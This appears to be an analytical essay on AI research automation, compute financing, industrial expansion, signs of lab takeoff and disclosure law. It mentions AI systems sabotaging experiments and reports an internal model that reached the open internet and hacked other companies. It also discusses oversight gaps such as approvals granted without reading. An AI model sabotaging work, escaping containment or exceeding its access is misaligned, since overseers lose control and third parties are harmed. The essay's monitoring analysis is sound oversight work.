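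In the scenario closest to the labs-first view, software research is fully automated but only 5% of tasks elsewhere are. Output in the model then becomes infinite within six years. An economy with 5% of its tasks newly automated would still look fairly ordinary, so this result supports the idea that labs could change first. But the result depends on that 5%, and on the rest of the economy continuing to buy chips and pay for research.

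These thresholds are low partly because the model assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between the tasks AI does and the tasks people do. Work that only people can do therefore doesn't become a bottleneck, as it does in Jones and Tonetti's weak-link model. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important but show that automating new tasks fast enough could offset them. They add that growth just above the threshold could take many decades to become explosive, so the 13% figure is better evidence that an explosion is possible than that one is near.

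Forethought is more confident in loops that include hardware. It gives a 65% chance that better chip designs could sustain accelerating progress by themselves and an 80% chance that producing more chips could. But these loops are slower because they require new factories and power plants. If an acceleration depends on them, the rest of the economy has more time to change before a lab has a transformative system.

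### Who pays for the chips

Labs now plan to buy far more computing power rather than manage with what they have. Anthropic has disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Nolan. That is about 13 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate and about 50 times its annual computing and infrastructure spending at the early-2026 rate.

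If the payments fell evenly over ten years, they would come to about $90 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue would have to rise by about a third just to match them, which would leave nothing to pay staff. That could happen quickly, since revenue grew about 47% in the third quarter. But if growth stopped, Anthropic would still owe the minimum payments. It already made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter.

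Labs therefore depend on the wider economy for customers and, where revenue falls short, for investors who expect customers later. Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investment pays for most of what labs spend. This makes broad economic gains less necessary in the short run, because investors can finance an acceleration in research before it raises productivity elsewhere. But if investors lost confidence, the acceleration could halt even while research was going well.

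A software-only speed-up, if short enough, could finish before this dependence slowed it. A lab can keep using its existing chips without buying more, as long as it keeps paying for them. The table shows how long progress would take to become ten times as fast, using the software equation with a λ of 1. Software efficiency now doubles about every 4.5 months. The last column assumes that automation has already cut this to one month, in line with Forethought's rough guess of a month or two.

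| r | Starting from one doubling in 4.5 months | Starting from one doubling a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 23 months | 5 months |
| 1.07 | 7.6 years | 20 months |
| Below 1 | Never | Never |

Investors could plausibly support a lab for five months or even two years based on its research results. Six quarters of losses at Anthropic's third-quarter rate would total $3.4 billion, a fifth of one quarter's revenue. Over seven or eight years, the lab would need products that many firms found worth paying for, so broad economic gains would have time to appear before transformative AI.

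Even a short acceleration would force a lab to choose between using its chips for research and using them to serve customers. Running millions of AI researchers would take computing power that now serves customers, cutting the revenue that pays for the chips. The choice would be harder if the model were better only at AI research, because most customers would have no reason to pay more for it. Buying extra chips would avoid the conflict, but a lab can't count on getting them in time. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

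## How long a lab breakthrough would take to reach the economy

If a lab fully automated its research, GDP would not change immediately, because at first the lab would only have better researchers. Those researchers would still have to build a system that is good at other work. The lab would then have to release the system and find enough chips to serve customers, and firms would have to change how they operate. Producing more physical goods would also take robots, factories and permits. Some of these steps can overlap, so the total delay would be shorter than if they happened one after another.

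### From the lab to its customers

In the faster of two scenarios that 80,000 Hours compares, AI research goes through an explosive phase of 3 to 12 months before the new systems start to change the economy. A lab can release a new system soon after it starts using it internally. Anthropic, for example, released Mythos Preview six weeks after staff began using it. But the lab doesn't fully control the release. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, recounts in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that the US government temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release (Binder, 2026).

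The lab also needs enough computing power to run the system for many customers. 80,000 Hours cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI's chips could have run about seven million AI workers at GPT-5's level in 2025. GPT-5 could not do most jobs, but if a later model could do an average employee's work and the lab could run seven million copies of it, they would add about 4% to the US workforce. With the labor elasticity of 0.6 that Erdil and Barnett use, output would rise by about 2.4%, roughly a normal year's growth.

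One lab's chips could therefore produce a visible effect, but only if the lab stopped using them for research. A much larger effect would require more chips. If the lab's stock doubled every seven months, like the world's, the lab could run ten times as many AI workers after about two years. If software efficiency also tripled each year, reaching that number would take about one year. It would take longer if the workers ran on a larger model that needed more computation per worker.

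Adoption by firms is harder to predict. Binder expects AI workers to enter the economy more like skilled laborers than like cars or trains, and notes that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. However, handing a department's work to AI is much harder than asking a chatbot a question, so it may spread more slowly.

### Robots, factories and permits

Software can spread in days, but each robot has to be built. In Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. They then consider what would happen if robots could suddenly do most manual work and demand were almost unlimited.

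New factories would be the first constraint. In China, a factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build, or 6 to 9 months if cost doesn't matter. In most Western countries it takes more than two years, though converting an existing car plant can take only 6 to 10 months. Tesla's Shanghai plant, one of the fastest examples, went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, not counting any time spent getting permits beforehand.

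The supply of parts also limits how fast robots could be built. A humanoid robot needs 20 to 40 reducers, the precision gears between its motors and joints, and Denain and Rivière calculate that the present supply of these gears is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. 80,000 Hours suggests that the world's car factories might make 100 million to one billion human-sized robots a year if they switched to robots. Those factories would soon run out of gears unless gear suppliers expanded too.

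Denain and Rivière think that if the surge in demand came at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. In Binder's example, a robot works around the clock in place of labor costing $30 an hour, so it does about $263,000 of work a year. Three million such robots would do about $790 billion of work a year, less than 1% of world output, and ten million would do about $2.6 trillion. Three years after the breakthrough in robotics, humanoids might therefore have only begun to show up in world GDP.

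### The case for rapid industrial expansion

Growth could be much faster once robots build factories and more robots. Forethought calls this an industrial explosion. According to 80,000 Hours, Forethought expects energy to limit robot production before raw materials do.

Binder estimates how fast an economy with robot workers could grow, using the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The US now consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, partly because extra factories are useless without people to staff them. If robots did the work, the economy could make its own workers and reinvest far more of its output. Binder calculates that physical output could then double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If people consumed half of the output, it would double every 20 months.

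These rates describe an economy that is already automated. In Binder's simulation of the transition from today's economy, total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years, then doubles again in two more. The prices of physical goods rise at first because investors compete with everyone else for machinery and construction workers.

Binder assumes no new technology and no superintelligence, so the build-out could be faster if advanced AI directed it. For example, AI might design robots that need fewer precision gears, or tell inexperienced workers how to install a production line. Denain and Rivière similarly assume that ordinary managers and engineers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that build robots. This may help explain why they think even 15 million robots a year by the end of 2030 would take unusual luck, while Binder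 expects tens of millions of robots within a few years.

### What could slow it down

Wartime production shows how fast industry can grow when governments remove most financial and legal obstacles. Denain and Rivière report that annual growth in US fighter plane production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold during the Second World War. But even with massive government funding, the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

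In peacetime, laws and local opposition would add delays, as they already have for data centers. Binder accepts that regulation would slow deployment but doubts that regulation could stop it, because a state or country that banned robots would lose the business to its neighbors. In Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a podcast interview with Fin Moorhouse, Binder defends roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation. The person who reposted Moorhouse's interview (2026) on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Binder's analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but does very little to establish how likely it is.

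That objection is fair. The tables are good evidence about what an automated economy needs to copy itself, but not about how soon firms and governments would allow it to. Binder calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error" next to the uncertainty about when AI will be able to do all human work, but those years matter a great deal for estimating how long a lab could have such a system before it showed up in GDP.

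### Mathematics before GDP

AI can have large effects without any growth in GDP. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published results on 372 open mathematics problems, which it attributed to an internal frontier model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved about 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%. According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, used internal Claude models on November 20 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

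The effect on mathematicians was immediate. Tim Santens, one of many contributors to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), said one result had seemed like "complete science fiction" and expected the discipline to change massively.

The effect on GDP was negligible. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so even at $1,000 per attempt, the total would be $4 million, excluding the cost of developing the model. The results would be valued in national accounts at roughly that amount, which is less than one seven-millionth of US GDP.

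Even knowledge that spreads instantly can take a long time to produce economic benefits, unless AI also takes over the work of applying it. Aaronson (2026), a theoretical computer scientist, writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One is a faster method for computing the Fourier transform, a calculation common in signal processing, but the improvement is far too small to be worth using. Aaronson does expect some of the ideas to have practical value once mathematicians understand them. When he first wrote, the day after the release, apparently no one had understood more than a few of the proofs.

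### Weaknesses in cryptography

Another discovery has already affected governments and companies. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. The remedy is to switch to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and is designed to withstand quantum computers.

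The companies had told the US government first. On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to switch faster to quantum-resistant encryption (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies also called for a faster transition (Kovacs, 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

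All this happened without any rise in output. A firm that spends a year replacing its encryption has no more to sell afterwards, so the work might lower its measured productivity. Avoiding a disaster is worth a lot, but GDP does not include that value.

The switch also shows how long adoption takes when the reasons to hurry are strong. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish several years from now but moved their deadline to the first half of 2027. Earlier in 2026, an executive order had moved the US government's deadline from 2035 to 2030, and Google is aiming for 2029. Those last two deadlines predate the announcement, so they may move again. Still, adoption apparently takes months for a well-informed company and years for a government with a lot of old equipment.

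### What these cases leave open

Neither case is an example of automated AI research. A mathematics problem has a precise statement, and a computer can check a formal proof. OpenAI's model made progress on only about 9% of the problems it received, but that is an excellent result when a computer can easily weed out the failures. There is no similarly easy way to check whether a choice of what to research in AI is a good one.

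Outsiders can tell even less about how much of the work the models did by themselves in the cryptography case, because Anthropic and OpenAI are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. Both cases show that consequences can arrive before economic statistics change, but they provide little evidence that AI can keep speeding up its own development or that transformative economic effects will follow soon.

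### Models that stay in the lab

All three discoveries came from models that the public could not use. A lab might keep its best model to itself to protect it from theft, to finish safety tests, or to use its chips for research instead of serving customers. It can also release a model but withhold some of its abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop attacks on widely used cryptography.

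The longer a lab holds back a model, and the faster it is improving its models, the further ahead of the public model its internal one will be. The table shows how many times longer the internal model's time horizon would be than the public model's, assuming steady progress. METR's latest estimate of the time horizon's doubling time is 3.6 months, and the last column shows a hypothetical lab whose research has sped up a great deal.

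| Time from internal use to release | Horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Horizon doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.3 times | 2.6 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 64 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | about 4,100 times |

A six-week delay in releasing a model matters little at the present pace. With monthly doublings, a six-month delay would leave customers, and anyone judging AI by its effects on them, with a very outdated picture of what AI can do. But a lab that holds back its models gives up revenue, and a rival may release something similar, so long delays would be expensive unless investors or a government paid for them.

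### How large a gap each view can allow

Under the labs-first view, a clear rise in GDP growth could come perhaps one to three years after a transformative capability. Release and computing power could take as little as a few months, so adoption would take up most of that time. Transforming the economy would probably take at least five years, because even in Binder's fast scenario, production takes several years to double once. These ranges are rough judgments, since nobody has observed such a transition.

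The broad-automation view implies almost no delay between a lab breakthrough and the first clear economic effects, because AI would already be doing much of the economy's ordinary work by the time it could replace researchers. 80,000 Hours describes an Epoch AI model of this kind, called GATE, which starts when AI can do 10% of economically important tasks. Under its default assumptions, GDP doubles within five years and annual growth reaches 20%. But once AI can do almost any job, the economy could still take several years to reach a completely different scale, because robots and power plants take time to build.

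On the slow-adoption view, the gap between a lab breakthrough and its economic effects could last decades, as it did with electricity. Slow incumbents alone would not cause so long a delay, because new firms could use AI from the start and take their customers. Such a delay is most plausible in fields such as medicine and construction, where new firms need the same permits as existing ones.

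## Which signs outsiders could watch

If a lab had automated much of its research, its models would improve faster, its agents would use more of its chips, and its researchers would spend their time differently. Outsiders can see some of these changes, but most appear only in the lab's own records, and each can have other causes.

Toner and colleagues group the possible signs into general AI capabilities, tests of AI research skills, and changes inside companies. Capabilities and test scores can change early, because AI has to be able to do a task before a lab can hand it over. Changes inside companies come later but reflect real use. Toner and colleagues also order research skills from engineering, through conducting experiments and proposing ideas, up to setting strategy. Most benchmarks cover the lower-level skills, so direct evidence about the highest-level ones may arrive only shortly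 before full automation. The time AI takes to progress from one level to the next could give some earlier warning.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics, ranging from how researchers spend their time to how often AI systems try to sabotage experiments. They concede that many of these would record automation only after it had happened.

More data may not end the disagreement. Someone who expects slow progress can cite a model's trouble using a mouse and keyboard as a sign of limited intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress can blame the software that connects the model to the computer. Toner and colleagues found that both sides could explain away contrary evidence in this way. Doing so is harder if each side has stated its predictions in advance.

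### Capability and efficiency

Capability indexes are the easiest sign to follow because outsiders can test released models. But an index takes a while to show a change of pace. Suppose it normally rises one point a month, and new models often score three points above or below the trend. If progress became twice as fast, the index would be only three points above the old trend after three months, which could be chance. After nine months it would be nine points above, which would be hard to attribute to chance. Any delay in releasing models would add to the wait.

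A faster rise in AI capabilities also doesn't show that AI did the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics and attributes the acceleration to reasoning models.

Efficiency at fixed performance is closer to what automated research would change. Chan and colleagues define it as the yearly reduction in the compute needed to reach a given score. If a score that took 90 units of compute last year takes 30 this year, efficiency has tripled. At the same pace, the score would take 10 units next year. If software progress became twice as fast, efficiency would instead rise ninefold over that year, and the score would take about 3 units.

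This measure removes much, but not all, of the effect of larger training runs. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older network design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. A lab can therefore record a bigger efficiency gain from an old idea just by buying more chips. Efficiency can also improve while the best achievable score stays the same.

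Toner and colleagues rate measurements of research progress as especially valuable and feasible to collect, but collecting them is feasible mainly for the labs. In 2024, many labs stopped publishing how much compute they used in the first stage of training, so outsiders have to estimate it.

### Epoch AI's task list

Measures of capability and efficiency don't show which parts of a researcher's job AI already does. Economists often track automation with O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 US jobs into tasks, but its descriptions are too broad for AI research. One task it lists for computer scientists is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers almost everything they do.

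Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives a more detailed list of over sixty tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing experiments and systems, building code and datasets, running them, analyzing results, and communicating findings. Epoch AI rates AI's role in each task from 0 (none) to 5 (full autonomy), the scale Anthropic later used to rate Claude's work.

Epoch AI made the ratings itself and calls them quite subjective. A rising share of automated tasks could also be misleading, because automating some tasks raises productivity much more than automating others. Suppose research consists of 60 tasks that take equal time, and every project needs all of them. Each task automated would raise the share by the same amount. But automating the first would make researchers less than 2% more productive, while automating the 59th would double their productivity, from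 30 times the original level to 60 times.

The list also describes how people do research now. AI agents may not need to write memos to each other, for example, and they might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research. Even so, the list gives labs and outside researchers a common vocabulary.

### Compute, agents and human review

A lab that relied more on AI agents for research would give them more compute. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing the compute that a lab's own agents use with the compute that serves customers. If both triple in a year, the lab may simply have grown, but if customer use triples while the internal agents' use grows 20-fold, the lab is relying more on its agents.

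The share of an AI company's computing power used by research agents would rise early, as soon as researchers handed over work and before that work produced results. But it measures what goes into research, so it would be the same whether the agents were making discoveries or wasting computing power. It would also rise if customer demand fell, even if the research had not changed.

Figures on agent use have similar problems. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agent computing a day, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Kahn suggests that a few people are comfortable directing many agents while most use them sparingly. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI's compute had also grown a lot.

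The kind of work agents do is a more revealing sign than how much they run. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's six categories and found that all six grew between January and August. Technical help and monitoring training runs grew notably, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. A large rise in planning would be a stronger sign of automated research, because people still mostly do that work themselves. OpenAI also reported that researchers were asking colleagues for technical help less often, and that one team had stopped holding its help sessions. This evidence is indirect, but it reflects researchers' behavior and not just their beliefs about AI.

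Chan and colleagues propose software that would classify what researchers do on their screens and report how much time they spend running their own experiments, directing agents and checking agents' work. A shift from experimenting to checking would suggest that AI was doing more of the research. If checking time later fell, the agents might have become more reliable, or people might have become less careful. Records of errors would help show which had happened. For example, if checking time halved and random audits found no more errors than before, the agents would probably have improved.

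Lists of what agents may do without approval could give earlier warning, because a lab would normally grant permission before agents started launching large training runs on their own. But practice can differ from the written rules. Requiring approval adds no supervision if the person responsible approves every request without reading it.

### Public discoveries

If AI is speeding up research, the public record of discoveries might show it. In METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for a change in the pace of discovery around January 2026 in software security, mathematics and algorithms.

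Reports of security flaws accelerated most sharply. Developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by August 5. Microsoft's count was running at about 2.5 times the 2025 rate, although only 1.3% of the entries mentioned AI. The danger grew less than the number of flaws. In one database, newly reported flaws rose 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to have exploited rose 10%.

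Cunningham and Rush found that progress in mathematics had probably accelerated, but that the acceleration was hard to measure. By August, AI had helped to solve three problems from well-known lists. The acceleration became much clearer in October, when OpenAI released results on 372 problems. That release also shows why publication dates are an imperfect guide to when discoveries happen, since a company can publish months of them in one day.

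Cunningham and Rush found no clear acceleration in any of seven series on algorithms, the field most relevant to AI research. The series included the NanoGPT speedrun and Stockfish, a chess program whose rating has risen by about 50 points a year since 2013, with no acceleration.

Labs may be making such discoveries and keeping them secret. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both announced that AI found ways to make their own systems more efficient. Anthropic also restricted how much its Fable 5 model would help users develop frontier models, so outsiders may have weaker tools for this work than the company's own staff. But a lab has little reason to hide a better chess program, so secrecy can't easily explain why all seven series were flat. They may instead be flat because people spent far more on using AI to find security flaws, or because AI is worse at improving programs that experts have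 already refined for years.

### Stanford's economic tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Takeoff Tracker* follows 12 indicators for signs of explosive economic growth driven by AI. Three of them come from a 2021 paper by William Nordhaus on whether such growth was near. For each indicator, the researchers fit a trend to data up to 2019 and simulate the range of values that ordinary fluctuations would produce if the trend had stopped in 2010. The latest yearly average counts as strong evidence of takeoff if it falls in the top 5% of that range, and as mild evidence if it falls in the next 15%.

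| Grade | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Computing equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research assets; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, labor productivity and total factor productivity (TFP); real interest rates; energy consumption; two measures of how much of a product's price goes to owners of capital along its supply chain |

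The tracker's overall verdict is that there is "no decisive evidence of takeoff at present". Even the two strong grades are weak evidence about AI, because both indicators have continued upward trends that began long before AI agents. Five of the 12 indicators earn a mild or strong grade, but an average of 2.4 would do so by chance if nothing had changed since 2010, and several of the five measure overlapping things.

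The researchers deliberately left out more speculative early signs, so most of the tracker's indicators would respond late to a breakthrough inside a lab, as GDP would. Real interest rates could move sooner. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them higher rates. But this would happen only if savers knew about the breakthrough and believed in it, and government borrowing can raise rates too.

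### What each view predicts

The table lists the most useful signs. The predictions are inferred from each view's assumptions, and people who hold a view may not accept all of those predictions.

| Sign | Labs-first view | Broad-automation view | Slow-adoption view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency gains at fixed performance | Speed up sharply before the economy changes | Speed up modestly until AI can also do most office work | Speed up, then level off as human or physical steps limit research |
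| Capability on open-ended tasks | Catches up first in AI research | Catches up in research and office work at about the same time | Continues to lag well behind capability on checkable tasks |
| Compute for internal agents compared with customers | Internal use grows faster | Customer use grows at least as fast | Internal use may grow without much faster progress |
| Human review | Falls at labs years before it falls elsewhere | Falls at labs and other employers together | Takes up a growing share of researchers' time |
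| Gap between internal and released models | Widens as research speeds up | Stays small, because selling ordinary work is worth more | Stays small, or matters little because firms adopt slowly |
| Public discoveries | Speed up in AI methods, unless labs hide them | Speed up alongside wider gains in output | Speed up mainly where answers are easy to check |
| Stanford's economic indicators | Mostly neutral until late, then change quickly | Productivity rises before AI can replace researchers | Change gradually over decades |

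Efficiency gains are the best test of whether research is speeding up, but they don't show whether ordinary work is changing too. To distinguish the labs-first view from the broad-automation view, outsiders would need the same measurements from labs and other employers. How often staff correct an AI agent would be a good measure, since a bank can record it just as a lab can.

### Who controls the evidence

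Companies hold most of these measurements and have reasons to distort them. A lab that is raising money benefits if investors think its research is accelerating. Chan and colleagues note that it might also understate automation because it fears government intervention, and it has secrets to keep from rivals. A lab can impress investors and still protect its secrets by choosing what to publish. Hours of agent work sound impressive but reveal little, and a competitor would learn much more from efficiency gains. OpenAI has published detailed figures on agent hours, and Anthropic removed estimates of algorithmic progress from METR's assessment.

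Outside access would make selective reporting harder. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report the most sensitive figures confidentially to governments, perhaps to be published as industry totals. Toner and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which the government gets the details and the public gets a general account. They warn that strict legal requirements could backfire, because companies that now share information informally might let their lawyers decide what to disclose.

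OpenAI argues that it and other companies should have to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement, and it sets out a detailed plan in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Companies would publish reports on how they track that progress, with redactions for security and trade secrets. They would also share measurements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, and outside assessors certified by the center would check them periodically. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called in September for mandatory safety rules that would go further, with auditors, governments and international bodies to enforce them.

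The plan would give outsiders more information than they have now, but it also serves OpenAI's interests, since the federal rules would override state laws on the same risks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the plan's obligations must be met in sequence and have prerequisites it doesn't state. For example, companies can't publish comparable reports until someone has defined what they should measure. If companies decide what to redact, the public versions could also leave out the most informative evidence.

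In August 2026, the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, called for labs to publish far more about automated research, including how they divide their compute and how often people intervene in agents' work, but opposed a legal mandate for those metrics. It would make disclosure mandatory only for risk management, serious incidents and the principles that companies train their models to follow. This would avoid writing poor metrics into law, but companies could still choose not to publish the most useful figures.

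### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, covers some of what happens inside labs. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ calculations, and it places stricter duties on large developers (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). Developers' published safety frameworks must cover how they review risks before using a model extensively inside the company, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025).

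Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but *SB 53* exempts these summaries from public records law. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) says that developers must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within a day if someone could soon be killed or badly hurt. The public gets only anonymized annual summaries. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, which may matter more if a lab is hiding something. Fines are capped at $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

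None of these rules requires a lab to disclose how much of its research AI does. The Institute for Progress reports that federal and state laws require almost no public disclosure of this kind. It also says that neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose that an internal model had reached the open internet and hacked other companies. European rules do little more to reveal automated research, according to Toner and colleagues, and the EU's AI Act may not cover models that a company uses only internally and outside the EU.

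Two bills before Congress in August 2026 would go further. The FRONTIER Act would require confidential reports to the Department of Commerce on catastrophic risks from internal use, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act comes closest to covering automated research, because it would require a report when an internal model showed, without prompting, that it could materially speed up or automate the development of advanced AI.
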